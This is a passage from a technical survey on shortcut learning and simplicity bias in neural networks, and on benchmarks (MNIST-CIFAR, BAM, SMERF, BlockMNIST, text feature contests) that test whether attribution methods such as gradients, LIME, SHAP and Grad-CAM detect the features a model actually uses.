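where w₁ and w₂ are the unit's weights on the two coordinates, w̄ holds its weights on the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is zero when w₂ = 0 and stays tiny while w₂ is tiny. Meanwhile, the growing weight on x₁ raises every example's margin by about η/4 per step. After about 4/η steps the margins approach 1 and the hinge loss runs out, before the slab weight has had time to grow.

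The result is surprising because a network that used both coordinates would keep the classes further from the decision boundary, and several earlier theories predicted that training would find such large-margin solutions. However, the proof depends on the loss reaching zero. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, never quite reaches zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the network would eventually learn to use the slab if trained for longer.

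### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah and colleagues' experiments suggest that longer training doesn't help much. In one, the data had one linear feature and 249 five-slab features, each sufficient to predict the label, and the network had a hidden layer of 2,000 units. The network still ranked the two classes perfectly after randomisation of all 249 slab features, but randomising the linear feature reduced its ranking to chance. On smaller versions of the data, changing the optimiser, the activation function or the scale of the starting weights made no difference.

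Four standard convolutional networks trained on MNIST-CIFAR all relied on the digit alone. Randomising the photograph did not affect how well their scores ranked the classes, while randomising the digit brought the ranking close to chance. The photographs would have been useful, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% when trained on only the cars and trucks. The outcome was the same when ones and fours were paired with the vehicles, and when airplanes and ships replaced the vehicles.

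### Predictive power and prominence

MNIST-CIFAR alone can't show that simplicity determines which feature a model prefers, because the digits are also more predictive in practice. A network can classify the zeros and ones almost perfectly but reaches only 95.4% accuracy on the photographs.

The synthetic data separate the two properties. In the experiment described in the previous section, networks relied on a linear feature that was 95% accurate and ignored 49 seven-slab features that were each 100% accurate. This result held for the best of 180 combinations of training settings. The networks scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had memorised most of the training examples that the linear feature got wrong, although any one of the seven-slab features would have classified them correctly.

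Predictive power still matters in other settings. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the intended feature always predicts the label, and a simpler shortcut agrees with it on a share λ of examples. Raising λ had little effect on how long the network took to learn the intended feature until λ passed a threshold, after which the time rose sharply. A shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature also slowed learning. But even with λ at 0.99, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly.

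This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues supplied new examples throughout training, so their network couldn't memorise the exceptions, whereas Shah and colleagues reused the same 40,000. The features also differed, so memorisation may not fully explain the conflict. If a benchmark has a small, fixed training set, a few conflict cases may not make the network learn the harder feature.

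A third property is prominence, meaning how much of the input a feature occupies or how large its values are. It doesn't explain the results above, because the two halves of an MNIST-CIFAR image have the same number of pixels, and the linear feature that models relied on was only one of 250 dimensions. Shah and colleagues add that their theorem holds even when the gap between the classes is much smaller in the linear coordinate than in the slab. Prominence may matter more in text, where one feature can affect every word and another can appear only once.

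### Present in the network but not used by the output

A network can also encode a feature that its output doesn't use. To test whether a feature is encoded, researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the feature from an inner layer's activity. The swaps described in the previous section test whether the output uses the feature. An explanation that reports everything a probe can find would produce false alarms by including features the output doesn't use.

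Qiu and colleagues found that the hidden units in their networks split into two groups, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. The shortcut group remained even after the network learned the intended feature well. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data made the network more reliable, mainly by lowering the weights on the shortcut units. This made the output depend less on the shortcut, though it was still present in the hidden layer.

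In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues measured the same gap on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, which pairs each digit with one category of photograph. One network processed the digit and another the photograph, and a single linear layer combined their outputs. The model scored 99.84% on ordinary test images. To test how well it could classify images using only the photographs, the researchers replaced the digit network's output with its average over all digits.

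| What was trained | Accuracy from photographs alone |
|---|---|
| Whole model, on ordinary joined images | 51.9% |
| The same model, with only its last layer retrained on images with shuffled digits | 65.1% |
| Whole model from scratch, on images with shuffled digits | 88.5% |

The 13-point gap between the first two rows comes from information that the model had encoded but its last layer wasn't using. The further 23 points come from information the model could have learned from the photographs but didn't, so most of the loss in this experiment was due to features it never learned.

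The 51.9% is far above the 10% expected by chance, so this model used the photographs to some extent. That doesn't contradict the two-class result, because here the photographs had their own network and the test removed the digits instead of swapping them.

Addepalli and colleagues suggest that last layers favour simple features because the inner layers contain many copies of them. In a network trained on coloured digits, 26 of the 32 values feeding the last layer closely tracked colour and only 4 tracked shape. Suppose two features are equally informative about the label, and the inner layer holds d copies of the first and one of the second. The linear classifier with the largest margin gives each of these d + 1 values the same weight, 2/(d + 1), so the first feature gets d times as much total weight as the second.

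Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a small four-layer network to use the photographs in the original two-class dataset, without changing the data or telling the network which half to use. The procedure trains the network repeatedly:

1. Train the network until it converges.
2. Decompose each weight matrix into input directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and store the top three.
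3. Restart from new random weights and train again, removing the stored directions from the weights and their updates at every step.
4. Add the new top three directions to the store and repeat.

In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Later rounds blocked these and then finer digit patterns, until the network had to use the photographs. Yunis tested each round by replacing one half of every image with an example of the opposite class, which makes every test image a conflict case. In early rounds, swapping the photograph changed almost nothing, while swapping the digit gave nearly 100% error. In late rounds, swapping the photograph gave more than 60% error. Because there are only two classes, each of these errors means the network followed the photograph.

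Probes showed a much smaller change. Yunis combined the middle layers of five networks and trained a probe to tell cars from trucks. It scored 65.1% for early rounds and 69.3%, give or take about 4 points, for late ones. Accuracy therefore rose by only 4.2 points, although the networks had gone from ignoring the photographs to mostly following them. Yunis cautions that the probe was large enough to do much of the classification itself, so even the 65.1% may overstate what the early networks had learned. The procedure is also limited as a general remedy, since in larger image networks it gave no clear improvement over retraining from different random weights.

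### Contests between features of text

In 2026, researchers applied the same two-by-two design to text, with enough pairs of features to test whether the model's preference is predictable. For example, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, which it classified by language.

The experiments covered 37 binary features, including language, hedging, emotional tone, lying and the presence of a planted word. These gave 663 usable pairs. Training on both ways of matching the classes in each pair produced 1,326 contests, all on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. One language model wrote passages with the required combination of features, and another checked them. The researchers then either fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights on the classification task or left Qwen unchanged and trained a linear probe on its internal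 activations, averaged over the passage.

They scored each contest by the log-odds that the classifier gave to feature A's answer over feature B's, averaged over the two kinds of conflict case. They then fitted one number to each feature, its *strength* s, so that

score(A against B) ≈ s_A − s_B.

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. To test the fit, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time and predicted the winner from strengths fitted to the other pairs. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. This shows that the strengths can predict results for new pairs, but they can't explain why a feature wins because they are themselves calculated from wins and losses.

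For probes, a short calculation accounts for most of this. Suppose feature A shifts the average activity by +u or −u depending on its class, and feature B shifts it by +v or −v. The training classes then differ along the direction u + v, and a simple probe scores passages along that direction. A conflict case is shifted by u − v, so its score is

(u − v)·(u + v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖².

The model prefers the feature that shifts its internal activity more, and the squared length of that shift serves as the feature's strength. The probes' measured strengths closely followed the size of these shifts. The size of the shift is a kind of prominence inside the model rather than in the input. Features that run through a whole passage, such as language or replacing letters with digits, were among the strongest, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

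The features ranked differently under fine-tuning than under probing. The researchers call the relationship between the two sets of strengths weak, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across the 37 features. Some planted strings were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the average activity would suggest. When the prompt named the feature to classify by, fine-tuned models usually moved towards that feature, while probes hardly moved. A feature's strength therefore depends on the training method, so a designer can't measure it with a probe and assume the result holds for a fine-tuned model.

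The direction of the correlation can also affect which feature a model learns. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the training data paired confident passages with happy ones and hedged passages with sad ones, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. Reversing the pairing also changed which feature was learned when sycophancy competed with hedging or with remarks in parentheses. Nearly all such flips occurred under fine-tuning. Probes are largely unaffected because, in the calculation above, reversing the pairing swaps u + v and u − v, which leaves their product unchanged. Flips were more common when the two features were related inside the model, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict them.

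The researchers had serious doubts about their own pipeline. An automated system ran most of the experiments, and it sometimes misunderstood its instructions. The researchers checked its write-ups and spot-checked that the code reproduced the main numbers, but they did not review the code in detail. They thought at least one conclusion was more likely than not to be wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%. They worried most about the generated passages, because they had checked only a sample of them.

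If the passages meant to be sad also tended to be shorter or plainer, the strength of "mood" would include that difference and still accurately predict which feature the model prefers in held-out pairs. The flips are less certain than the overall ranking, because retraining on the same data sometimes changed which of two closely matched features the model preferred.

### Choosing pairs for a benchmark

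If models always rely on the same feature, a benchmark tests explanations on only one kind of model. For example, a heat map method that highlights sharp, high-contrast strokes in any image, regardless of the model, would mark the digit on MNIST-CIFAR. It would appear correct for every network that Shah and colleagues trained. To reveal that the method ignores the model, the benchmark also needs networks that rely on the photograph.

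The most dependable way to make a model use the photographs is to shuffle the digits during training, as Addepalli and colleagues did for the last row of the table. The images are of the same kind as before, but a correct explanation has to change to reflect the model's use of the photographs. Only one feature was predictive during this model's training, so it serves as a control and can't replace the confounded model.

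Another option is to pair two features of similar difficulty. When Shah and colleagues used only five-slab features, networks with different random starting weights relied on different ones. A single dataset can therefore produce models with different shortcuts, as long as the evaluator measures which features each model relies on. In the text experiments, though, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs on closely matched features gave the same answer to nearly every input and used neither feature.

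Adding some conflict cases to the training data can also change which feature a model prefers. In the text experiments, the researchers added one of the two conflict cells, labelled according to the weaker feature, and kept the other for testing. This shifted the model's preference towards the weaker feature in nearly every contest, and was enough for it to classify the unseen cell correctly in 69% of cases. It failed consistently when the original gap in strength was large, so it's more useful for a moderately uneven pair than for a very uneven one, such as a digit and a photograph.

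Reversing the match between the classes takes even less work, since it only requires pairing the existing source data differently, such as zeros with trucks and ones with automobiles. The model would probably rely on the digit again for a pair of features as uneven as this one, but for closer pairs, training on both versions can show whether the choice of shortcut depends on how the designer happened to match the classes.

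## Whether an explanation finds a shortcut the model uses

An explanation is a *hit* if it marks a shortcut that the model relies on. It misses if it leaves the shortcut out or marks it too faintly for a reader to notice. Heat maps rarely give any pixel a score of exactly zero, so the evaluator needs a number for how strongly an explanation marks a block and something to compare it with.

### Scoring a hit

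The usual number is the block's *attribution share*. If an explanation gives input dimension i the score sᵢ, the share of block b is

share(b) = (sum of |sᵢ| over b) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all dimensions).

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, call this Attr%. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative scores within a block from cancelling.

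The flower block's chance level in Iris-Cancer is about 12%, but a single explanation can exceed this by chance. For example, if the 34 magnitudes are independent draws from an exponential distribution, the flower block's share is above 20% in about one explanation in twelve. Evaluators should therefore average over many rows or compare the observed share with the spread that random scores produce.

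Beating chance is a weak test, though. If an explanation puts 20% on the flowers and 80% on the tumours, most readers would conclude that the model uses the tumours. If swaps show that the model uses only the flowers, the flowers' share should be close to 100%. If the model uses both blocks, there is no agreed target. One candidate is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. With two blocks, it credits each block with the average of the accuracy that block adds on its own and the accuracy it adds when the other is already present.

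For Iris-Cancer, accuracy is 92% with both blocks, 81% with the tumours alone and 50% with neither. If accuracy with the flowers alone is F%, the flowers' credit is ½[(F − 50) + (92 − 81)] points out of a total of 42. F could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 92, so the flowers' target share could be anywhere from 13% to 63%. The accuracies that Ross and colleagues published show that the flowers deserve some credit, but leave the amount very uncertain.

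Many explanations are ranked lists, which need a different score. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses two. *Precision at k* is the fraction of the top k words that belong to a shortcut of k words, and *mean rank* is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find the whole shortcut. If the words of a two-word shortcut are in places 1 and 9, precision is 50% and the rank is 9. A reader who looks only at the top few words would then miss the second word, without which the rule makes no sense.

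Cutting a heat map down to its top pixels can also hide the fact that it highlights an irrelevant object. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a map that scores every pixel of the relevant object at 1 and every pixel of an irrelevant object at 0.8. If the evaluator keeps only as many top-scoring pixels as the relevant object contains, the map looks perfect. The relevant object's share of the attribution is 75% and the irrelevant object's is 24%, which is closer to what a person looking at the map would see.

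### Input gradients and LIME in 2017

Ross and colleagues compared input gradients with LIME on their three confounded datasets. On Toy Color, both methods marked the corner pixels for nine predictions, and Ross and colleagues inferred that the methods worked and that the network had learned the corner rule. But the explanations themselves were the main evidence for which rule the network had learned. Testing the network on an image that satisfies the corner rule but breaks the top-row rule would have provided an independent check.

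The Decoy MNIST comparison has firmer ground truth because it uses an image in which the digit and the swatch in the corner conflict. The network answered "3" for an image of a seven, and both methods marked the swatch. The gradients also marked dark pixels where an added stroke would make the seven look more or less like another digit. LIME also marked the body of the digit, because it blanks out whole patches at a time.

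On Iris-Cancer, input gradients were large on the flower columns, but LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, and changing how it perturbed the data didn't help. Since accuracy falls by 11 points without the flower columns, Ross and colleagues concluded that the gradients were more faithful to the model than LIME.

Ross and colleagues attribute LIME's failure to the type of data. LIME works best when it can hide a few meaningful chunks of the input, such as words or image patches, and see how the prediction changes. A petal length has no natural value that means "absent", so LIME has to shift it instead. They suggest that tables of continuous values may be a pathological case for LIME, and that gradients have an advantage there because they directly measure the effect of small continuous changes.

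How LIME presents its results may also have contributed. Suppose each of the four flower columns adds 1 to the model's score and a single tumour column adds 1.5. The flowers matter more as a block, by 4 to 1.5, but a list with one entry would name the tumour column. The explanation would then count as a miss even if LIME's coefficients were correct. Adding up the coefficients for each block would show whether this happened.

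Input gradients on tables depend on the units of each column. Converting petal length from centimetres to millimetres, and adjusting the model to give the same outputs, makes the gradient for that column ten times smaller. The flowers' share would then fall even though the model's behaviour had not changed. Comparisons between blocks are therefore only meaningful if all columns are on a common scale.

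A dataset of 100 rows can prove that LIME sometimes misses a shortcut, but not how often or why. Ross and colleagues used a different version of LIME for each of the three datasets, so the type of data and the version of the method changed together. Their 11-point drop is an average, so the network may not have relied on the flowers for the particular rows they explained.

### Forcing the model to use a known feature

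Zhou and colleagues made every feature except the shortcut useless, so that there was little doubt about which one the model used. They started with photographs of two similar bird species and replaced each label with the result of a coin toss, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that scores well above 50% on new images must be using the alteration. This removes the confound, since the network no longer has two useful features to choose between, but the correct attribution share for the alteration is close to 100%.

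They trained 100 networks in this way, with five types of alteration, and 70% of them reached more than 95% accuracy. They tested five methods on these networks: input gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and SHAP (which estimates a Shapley value for each part of the image). None of the methods consistently gave the altered region a share near 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, which is only 1.7 times the chance level. Its results varied a lot with the type of alteration.

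For some alterations, 100% may be too strict. A network might detect an unusually bright region by comparing it with its surroundings, in which case the surrounding pixels also affect the output. This doesn't apply to watermarks, which a network can recognise without using the surrounding pixels.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifiers reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. The researchers first tested *attention*, the set of weights by which a network combines information from different words. Many researchers had interpreted these weights as a measure of each word's importance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention in the first model. Their average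 share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%, still close to chance.

*Rationale models* did much better. One part of such a model selects words from the review, and another classifies the review from those words alone. When Zhou and colleagues set the selection rate between 7% and 15% of words, nearly all of these models selected the articles with almost perfect precision and recall. Part of this success comes from the design, because a classifier that never received an article could not have scored 97%. But the design doesn't prevent a model from selecting other words too. One model mostly selected the first few words of each review, which included just enough articles to classify it.

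Bastings and colleagues kept the original task and added a shortcut to it. They copied some examples from datasets of film reviews and online comments, inserted invented words into the copies and set the label by those words. In the easiest version, one word determines the label. In another, the order of two words determines it, so neither word is informative alone. To confirm that the models used the shortcut, the researchers tested them on examples where only the invented words predicted the label. These models scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

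Their results depended heavily on settings that users rarely think about. An input gradient for text gives each word a list of numbers, which the user must reduce to one score, for instance by taking the average or the list's length as a vector. The user must also decide whether to explain the model's probability or the raw score it is computed from. Bastings and colleagues tested six variants of the gradient method and eight of *integrated gradients*, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Some of the most popular variants did poorly even on simple shortcuts, and one that researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well on BERT, a widely used language model. A result for "gradients" or "LIME" is therefore hard to interpret without the exact settings.

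### When the model combines several features

So far, each model has relied on one feature or block. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called SMERF to test explanation methods on models with more complicated reasoning. The images are 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. There are 12 combinations of objects. Kim and colleagues chose the label for each combination, so they could train a network to follow a given rule and then check its accuracy on each combination separately.

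Two of their seven rules are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. In one of these, when the large box is present, the answer is 1 if the small box is also present and 0 if it isn't. When the large box is absent, the answer is 0 for the letter A and 1 for the letter B.

An explanation succeeds in SMERF if more than half of its attribution falls on the relevant objects. This is far above chance, since the large box takes up only 2.4% of the image. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but input gradients and SmoothGrad did not. Only one method, a version of DeepLIFT, succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. DeepLIFT traces differences from a reference input back through the layers. Under the complex rules, the average share on relevant objects fell for every method and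 was mostly below half. Only one method succeeded on every such combination for even one complex rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so a reader could not have told the rules apart.

The black background probably helped several methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. A black pixel has the value 0, so it gets no attribution whatever the network does. If the image contains a single white object, all the attribution falls on that object, which could account for part of these methods' advantage over plain gradients. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method fell far below half on its worst combination, even under the simple rules.

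Some of the failures under complex rules also depend on how Kim and colleagues define relevance. Under the rule above, the network answers 0 for an image with the large box, the letter B and no small box. Without the large box it would answer 1, while changing the letter makes no difference. The large box is therefore the right thing to mark, and most methods were clearly wrong to mark the letter more strongly. Under this rule, 13 of the 15 methods and variants had their lowest score on this combination.

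If the letter is an A instead, the ground truth is less clear. Removing the large box or changing the letter leaves the answer at 0, but doing both changes it to 1. By the four-version test described earlier, the two objects matter only together. SMERF still treats the large box as relevant and the letter as irrelevant, so an explanation that marks the letter counts as wrong, even though there is some justification for marking it.

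### Varying the strength of the shortcut

In a graded test, the evaluator trains a series of models with increasingly strong shortcuts and checks whether the explanations change accordingly. The evaluator only needs to know which direction the share should move, not a target share for each model. This makes graded tests useful for models that rely on both blocks. They also detect explanations that don't depend on the model, because those stay the same throughout the series.

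Zhou and colleagues varied how well the birds predicted the label. They kept each original label with probability r, from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1, and trained 120 networks. When r = 0.5, the alteration should receive all the attribution. As r rises, the network can also use the birds, and for a perfectly accurate network, the Shapley value only requires the alteration's share to be at least 1.5 − r, which is 50% when r = 1. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose. The share from input gradients stayed roughly within the allowed range, but only on images with the watermark. Zhou and colleagues found no such trend for the other alterations, even with SHAP.

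Another series varied how visible the alteration was while keeping the network's reliance on it high. SHAP gave watermarks a larger share of the attribution when the lettering was bigger, although the networks depended on them in every case. This is worrying because a reader is likely to notice a large watermark without help and needs the explanation most when the artefact is faint.

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) applied a graded test to concept-based explanations. Its own method, also called Hide and Seek, uses a model trained on images and text to find where a concept such as "smiling" appears in an image, then hides that region and records the change in the classifier's predicted probability. The paper compared this method with two older ones. TCAV uses the concept activation vectors described earlier. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, or PCBMs, train a simpler model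 to imitate the classifier using a list of concepts, and read each concept's importance from that model's weights.

They added a solid block of colour to a fraction of the training images, always in the same position, with a different colour for each class. They trained a separate classifier for each of 11 fractions, from 0% to 100%. To measure how much each classifier relied on the colour, they took its accuracy on clean images and subtracted its accuracy on a set in which the same fraction of images had blocks as in training. This gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifiers depend more on the colour.

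They then averaged the strength of attribution to real concepts, using 26 concepts for photographs of faces and 103 for everyday scenes. Attribution to the real concepts should weaken as the classifier relies more on the colour, so a good method should show a positive correlation between the two measures.

| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
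| PCBM with ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM with CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Hide and Seek was the only method with a strong positive correlation on both datasets. Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant. Two of the three PCBMs moved in the right direction on faces but in the wrong direction on scenes. The third did badly on faces mainly because its weights rose sharply at 100%, where the classifier's accuracy on clean images had collapsed, leaving little for the simpler model to reproduce.

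These correlations come from only 11 classifiers per dataset, so one unusual classifier can change them considerably. One passage in *Hide and Seek* describes the correlation as covering four shortcut rates, but the published p-values are consistent with a sample size of 11.

The more important limitation is that the test doesn't measure whether a method marks the coloured block, because none of the listed concepts refers to it. Someone with the whole series of classifiers could see attribution to smiles and hair fading, but a developer usually has one classifier and nothing to compare it with. Even with Hide and Seek, that developer would see weak scores for the listed concepts and still have to guess what the classifier was using instead.

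### When the shortcut is absent from the input

A model can also make a mistake because a shortcut it depends on is missing. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep, left images of cows unchanged, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell the two apart. On test images without squares, the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The likely cause of the error was the missing square, but a reader who saw only the Grad-CAM result might conclude that something about the animal had confused the network.

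Whether an explanation could have done better using the test image alone is debatable. The square is missing from that image, but the empty corner is still there, and filling it with red would probably change the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct if it falls anywhere an alteration could have been, even in images without one. In their experiments, the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The researchers suggest that the network predicts one class when it detects a watermark and the other class when it doesn't, so an explanation has no particular place to highlight when the watermark is absent.

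The type of explanation also matters. LIME can hide a watermark that is in the image, but it can't add one that is missing. Input gradients can sometimes respond to absent features because they measure how the output would change if an input value changed. When Ross and colleagues explained a classifier of newsgroup posts, the gradients identified words that were not in the post but would have affected the prediction if added. A missing red square is harder to detect with gradients, because adding it requires a large change to many pixels, and a gradient describes only small changes.

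Bacha and George look for the missing feature in the training data instead. Their method, *training feature attribution*, combines an influence method with a heat map:

1. For the test image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. Call it g_test.
2. Compute the same gradient, g_train, for each training image.
3. Score each training image by the cosine of the angle between g_train and g_test. A positive score means that a small training step on that image would also reduce the loss on the test image. A negative score means that it would increase the loss.
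4. For the images with the strongest scores, compute how the score changes with each pixel of the *training* image, and draw the result as a heat map.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heat map concentrated on the square. An ordinary influence method would have returned only the list of images, so the reader would have had to guess whether the sheep or the square mattered.

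Bacha and George tested the heat maps separately on CIFAR-10. They took 1,000 pairs of a test image and an influential training image, kept only some of the training image's pixels, and trained the network for one more step on what was left. When they kept the 20% of pixels that the heat map ranked highest, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20%, it rose by 0.083. The heat maps therefore contain information about which pixels affect the loss on the test image, although their advantage over random selection was no longer statistically clear when 70% of the pixels were kept.

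Bacha and George also ran a graded test with dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. To check whether the network had learned the shortcut, they created conflict cases by putting the same square on test images of ships. As the fraction rose, the network called more of these ships dogs, and more of the strongest attribution on the training images fell inside the square. The network still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. The heat maps therefore changed in the right direction as the network came to use the shortcut, but they were computed for only five ships at each fraction. These test images also contained the square, so the trend doesn't show how well the method works when the shortcut is absent, and the evidence for that comes from the sheep example.

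The sheep example also leaves out an obvious comparison, because Bacha and George ran Grad-CAM on the test image, which had no square, but not on the training images, which did. Ordinary heat maps of a few training sheep might have highlighted the square too, with much less work. Their method would still help a developer decide which training images to look at, which matters more when a shortcut appears in a small part of a large dataset than when it appears on every sheep.

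## Whether an explanation marks a feature the model ignores

A test that counts only how often an explanation marks a feature the model uses can't detect when it marks one the model ignores. Like the masking score described earlier, such a test gives a perfect score to a heat map with every pixel at the maximum value, because that map marks the swatch in every Decoy MNIST image, even though it is made without using the model.

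Hit rates are also a poor measure of less crude methods. Suppose one network in ten relies on the swatch, and a method marks the swatch for 95% of the networks that rely on it and 90% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 networks, the method marks the swatch for 95 that use it and 810 that don't. If a developer sees the swatch marked, the chance that the network uses it is 10.5%, barely more than the 10% before looking. If the method had marked the swatch for only 5% of the networks that ignore it, the chance would be 68%.

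### The same images with two sets of labels

To count false alarms, an evaluator needs features that a model is known to ignore. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, get them by training two networks on the same images. To build their dataset, BAM, they pasted cut-outs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object is a third to a half the size of the scene. Each pairing of object and scene appears in 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000.

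Unlike a confounded training set, BAM fills all 100 cells of the grid of classes equally, so the object carries no information about the scene, and the choice of label decides which feature a network can use. One network learns to name the object and the other learns to name the scene. Yang and Kim checked this by removing each feature in turn:

| Test images | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
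|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Without its own feature, each network does no better than chance (10%). Removing a feature can give misleading results, as the earlier experiments on blacked-out patches showed. Here, though, each network does slightly better when the other feature is removed, so the grey filling does not explain the scene network's drop to chance.

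An obvious test would be to explain the scene network and require low scores on the object. But a map of zeros would pass, just as a map of ones passes a test of hits. Yang and Kim therefore compare scores instead of judging them one at a time. They scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and take the average score inside the object's region. They then compute three measures from correctly classified images:

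- The *model contrast score* is the object's average score under the object network minus its average score under the scene network. A method that ignores the model gets zero.
- The *input dependence rate* uses only the scene network. It is the percentage of images in which the region gets a lower score with the object there than with the original piece of scene there. Random regions give about 50%.
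- The *input independence rate* is the percentage of images in which adding an object that doesn't change the network's output changes the region's score by less than 10%.

The last measure needs an object that is plainly visible but doesn't affect the network's outputs. Yang and Kim start with a dog in a scene and adjust its pixels slightly by gradient descent until the outputs for all classes are nearly the same as without the dog. In one example, the outputs with and without the dog differed by 0.2, compared with a total magnitude of 31.9, and the adjusted dog still looked like a dog. A map that highlights this dog would lead almost any reader to think, wrongly, that it mattered to the network.

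TCAV had the highest model contrast score, followed closely by Grad-CAM and then SmoothGrad. The other two measures don't apply to TCAV because it doesn't explain single images. Grad-CAM and plain input gradients had the best input dependence rates and were the only methods to do reasonably well on input independence. Most of the others, including integrated gradients, gave the harmless dog a much higher score than the scene behind it in over 80% of images. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, outlined the dog however little it mattered.

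Plain gradients did well on two measures but badly on model contrast, perhaps partly because of scaling. Suppose a method produces a few very bright pixels, and the object's average score is 0.04 under one network and 0.01 under the other. The contrast is only 0.03, although the score has fallen by three quarters. A smoother map that goes from 0.5 to 0.3, a smaller proportional drop, gets a contrast of 0.2. Grad-CAM also benefits from the size of the objects, which are large enough for its coarse cells.

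Yang and Kim also varied how many scene classes contained dogs. They pasted dogs into every image of one class, then two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a scene network each time. A dog identifies the scene if it appears only in bamboo forests, but it becomes less informative as dogs are added to more classes, and is useless once they are in all ten. TCAV and Grad-CAM followed this trend closely, and the other methods changed much less. However, the networks fell into two groups. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points when dogs were in one to six classes, and by at most 2 points when they were in seven or more. A high correlation here therefore mostly shows that a method can distinguish the two groups.

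### A digit and an empty block

Plain gradients did well on BAM but produce false alarms on BlockMNIST, a simpler dataset from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021). Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the *null block*, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole null block to zero almost never changed their predictions.

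The input gradients of these networks still highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attributed this to *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradients mark where the digit appears in other images as well as in this one. They tested the idea with a control dataset in which the digit is always on top. With the same null pattern, the gradients now highlighted the digit but not the null block. The marks are also unlikely to be left over from the network's random starting weights, because the researchers found no correlation between gradients before and after training.

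A reduced version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. The label y, which is +1 or −1, appears at random in one of the first five positions, and the other nine numbers are zero. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ therefore always equals y. For every input, the gradient of this sum is 1 at each of the first five positions and 0 at the last five. The zeros are correct, since the last five positions never matter, but the gradient is the same wherever the label appears, so it can't be used to tell which of the first five positions held it.

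A linear rule has the same gradient for every input, so it can't do better. A network with a hidden layer could, but Shah and colleagues prove that for an infinitely wide layer, one of the solutions with the largest margin also spreads its gradient equally over all the positions where the label might appear. A network with 10,000 hidden units did the same in practice. Leakage largely disappeared after adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to fool it. But adversarial training produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain an ordinary network.

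Whether the marks on the null block are false alarms depends on what the evaluator swaps. Replacing the square pattern with the pattern from another image doesn't change the output, so the network does not rely on the pattern. But if the evaluator treats the whole bottom half of the image as the block, the replacement from another image contains a digit half the time, and that digit may well change the output. The gradient reflects this sensitivity, much as gradients on newsgroup posts picked out words that were not in the post.

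Shah and colleagues accept that gradients include such hypothetical changes, but they object that people use heat maps to see what mattered in a particular image. This objection seems right for shortcut detection, because a developer who saw the null block highlighted would investigate a harmless pattern of lines.

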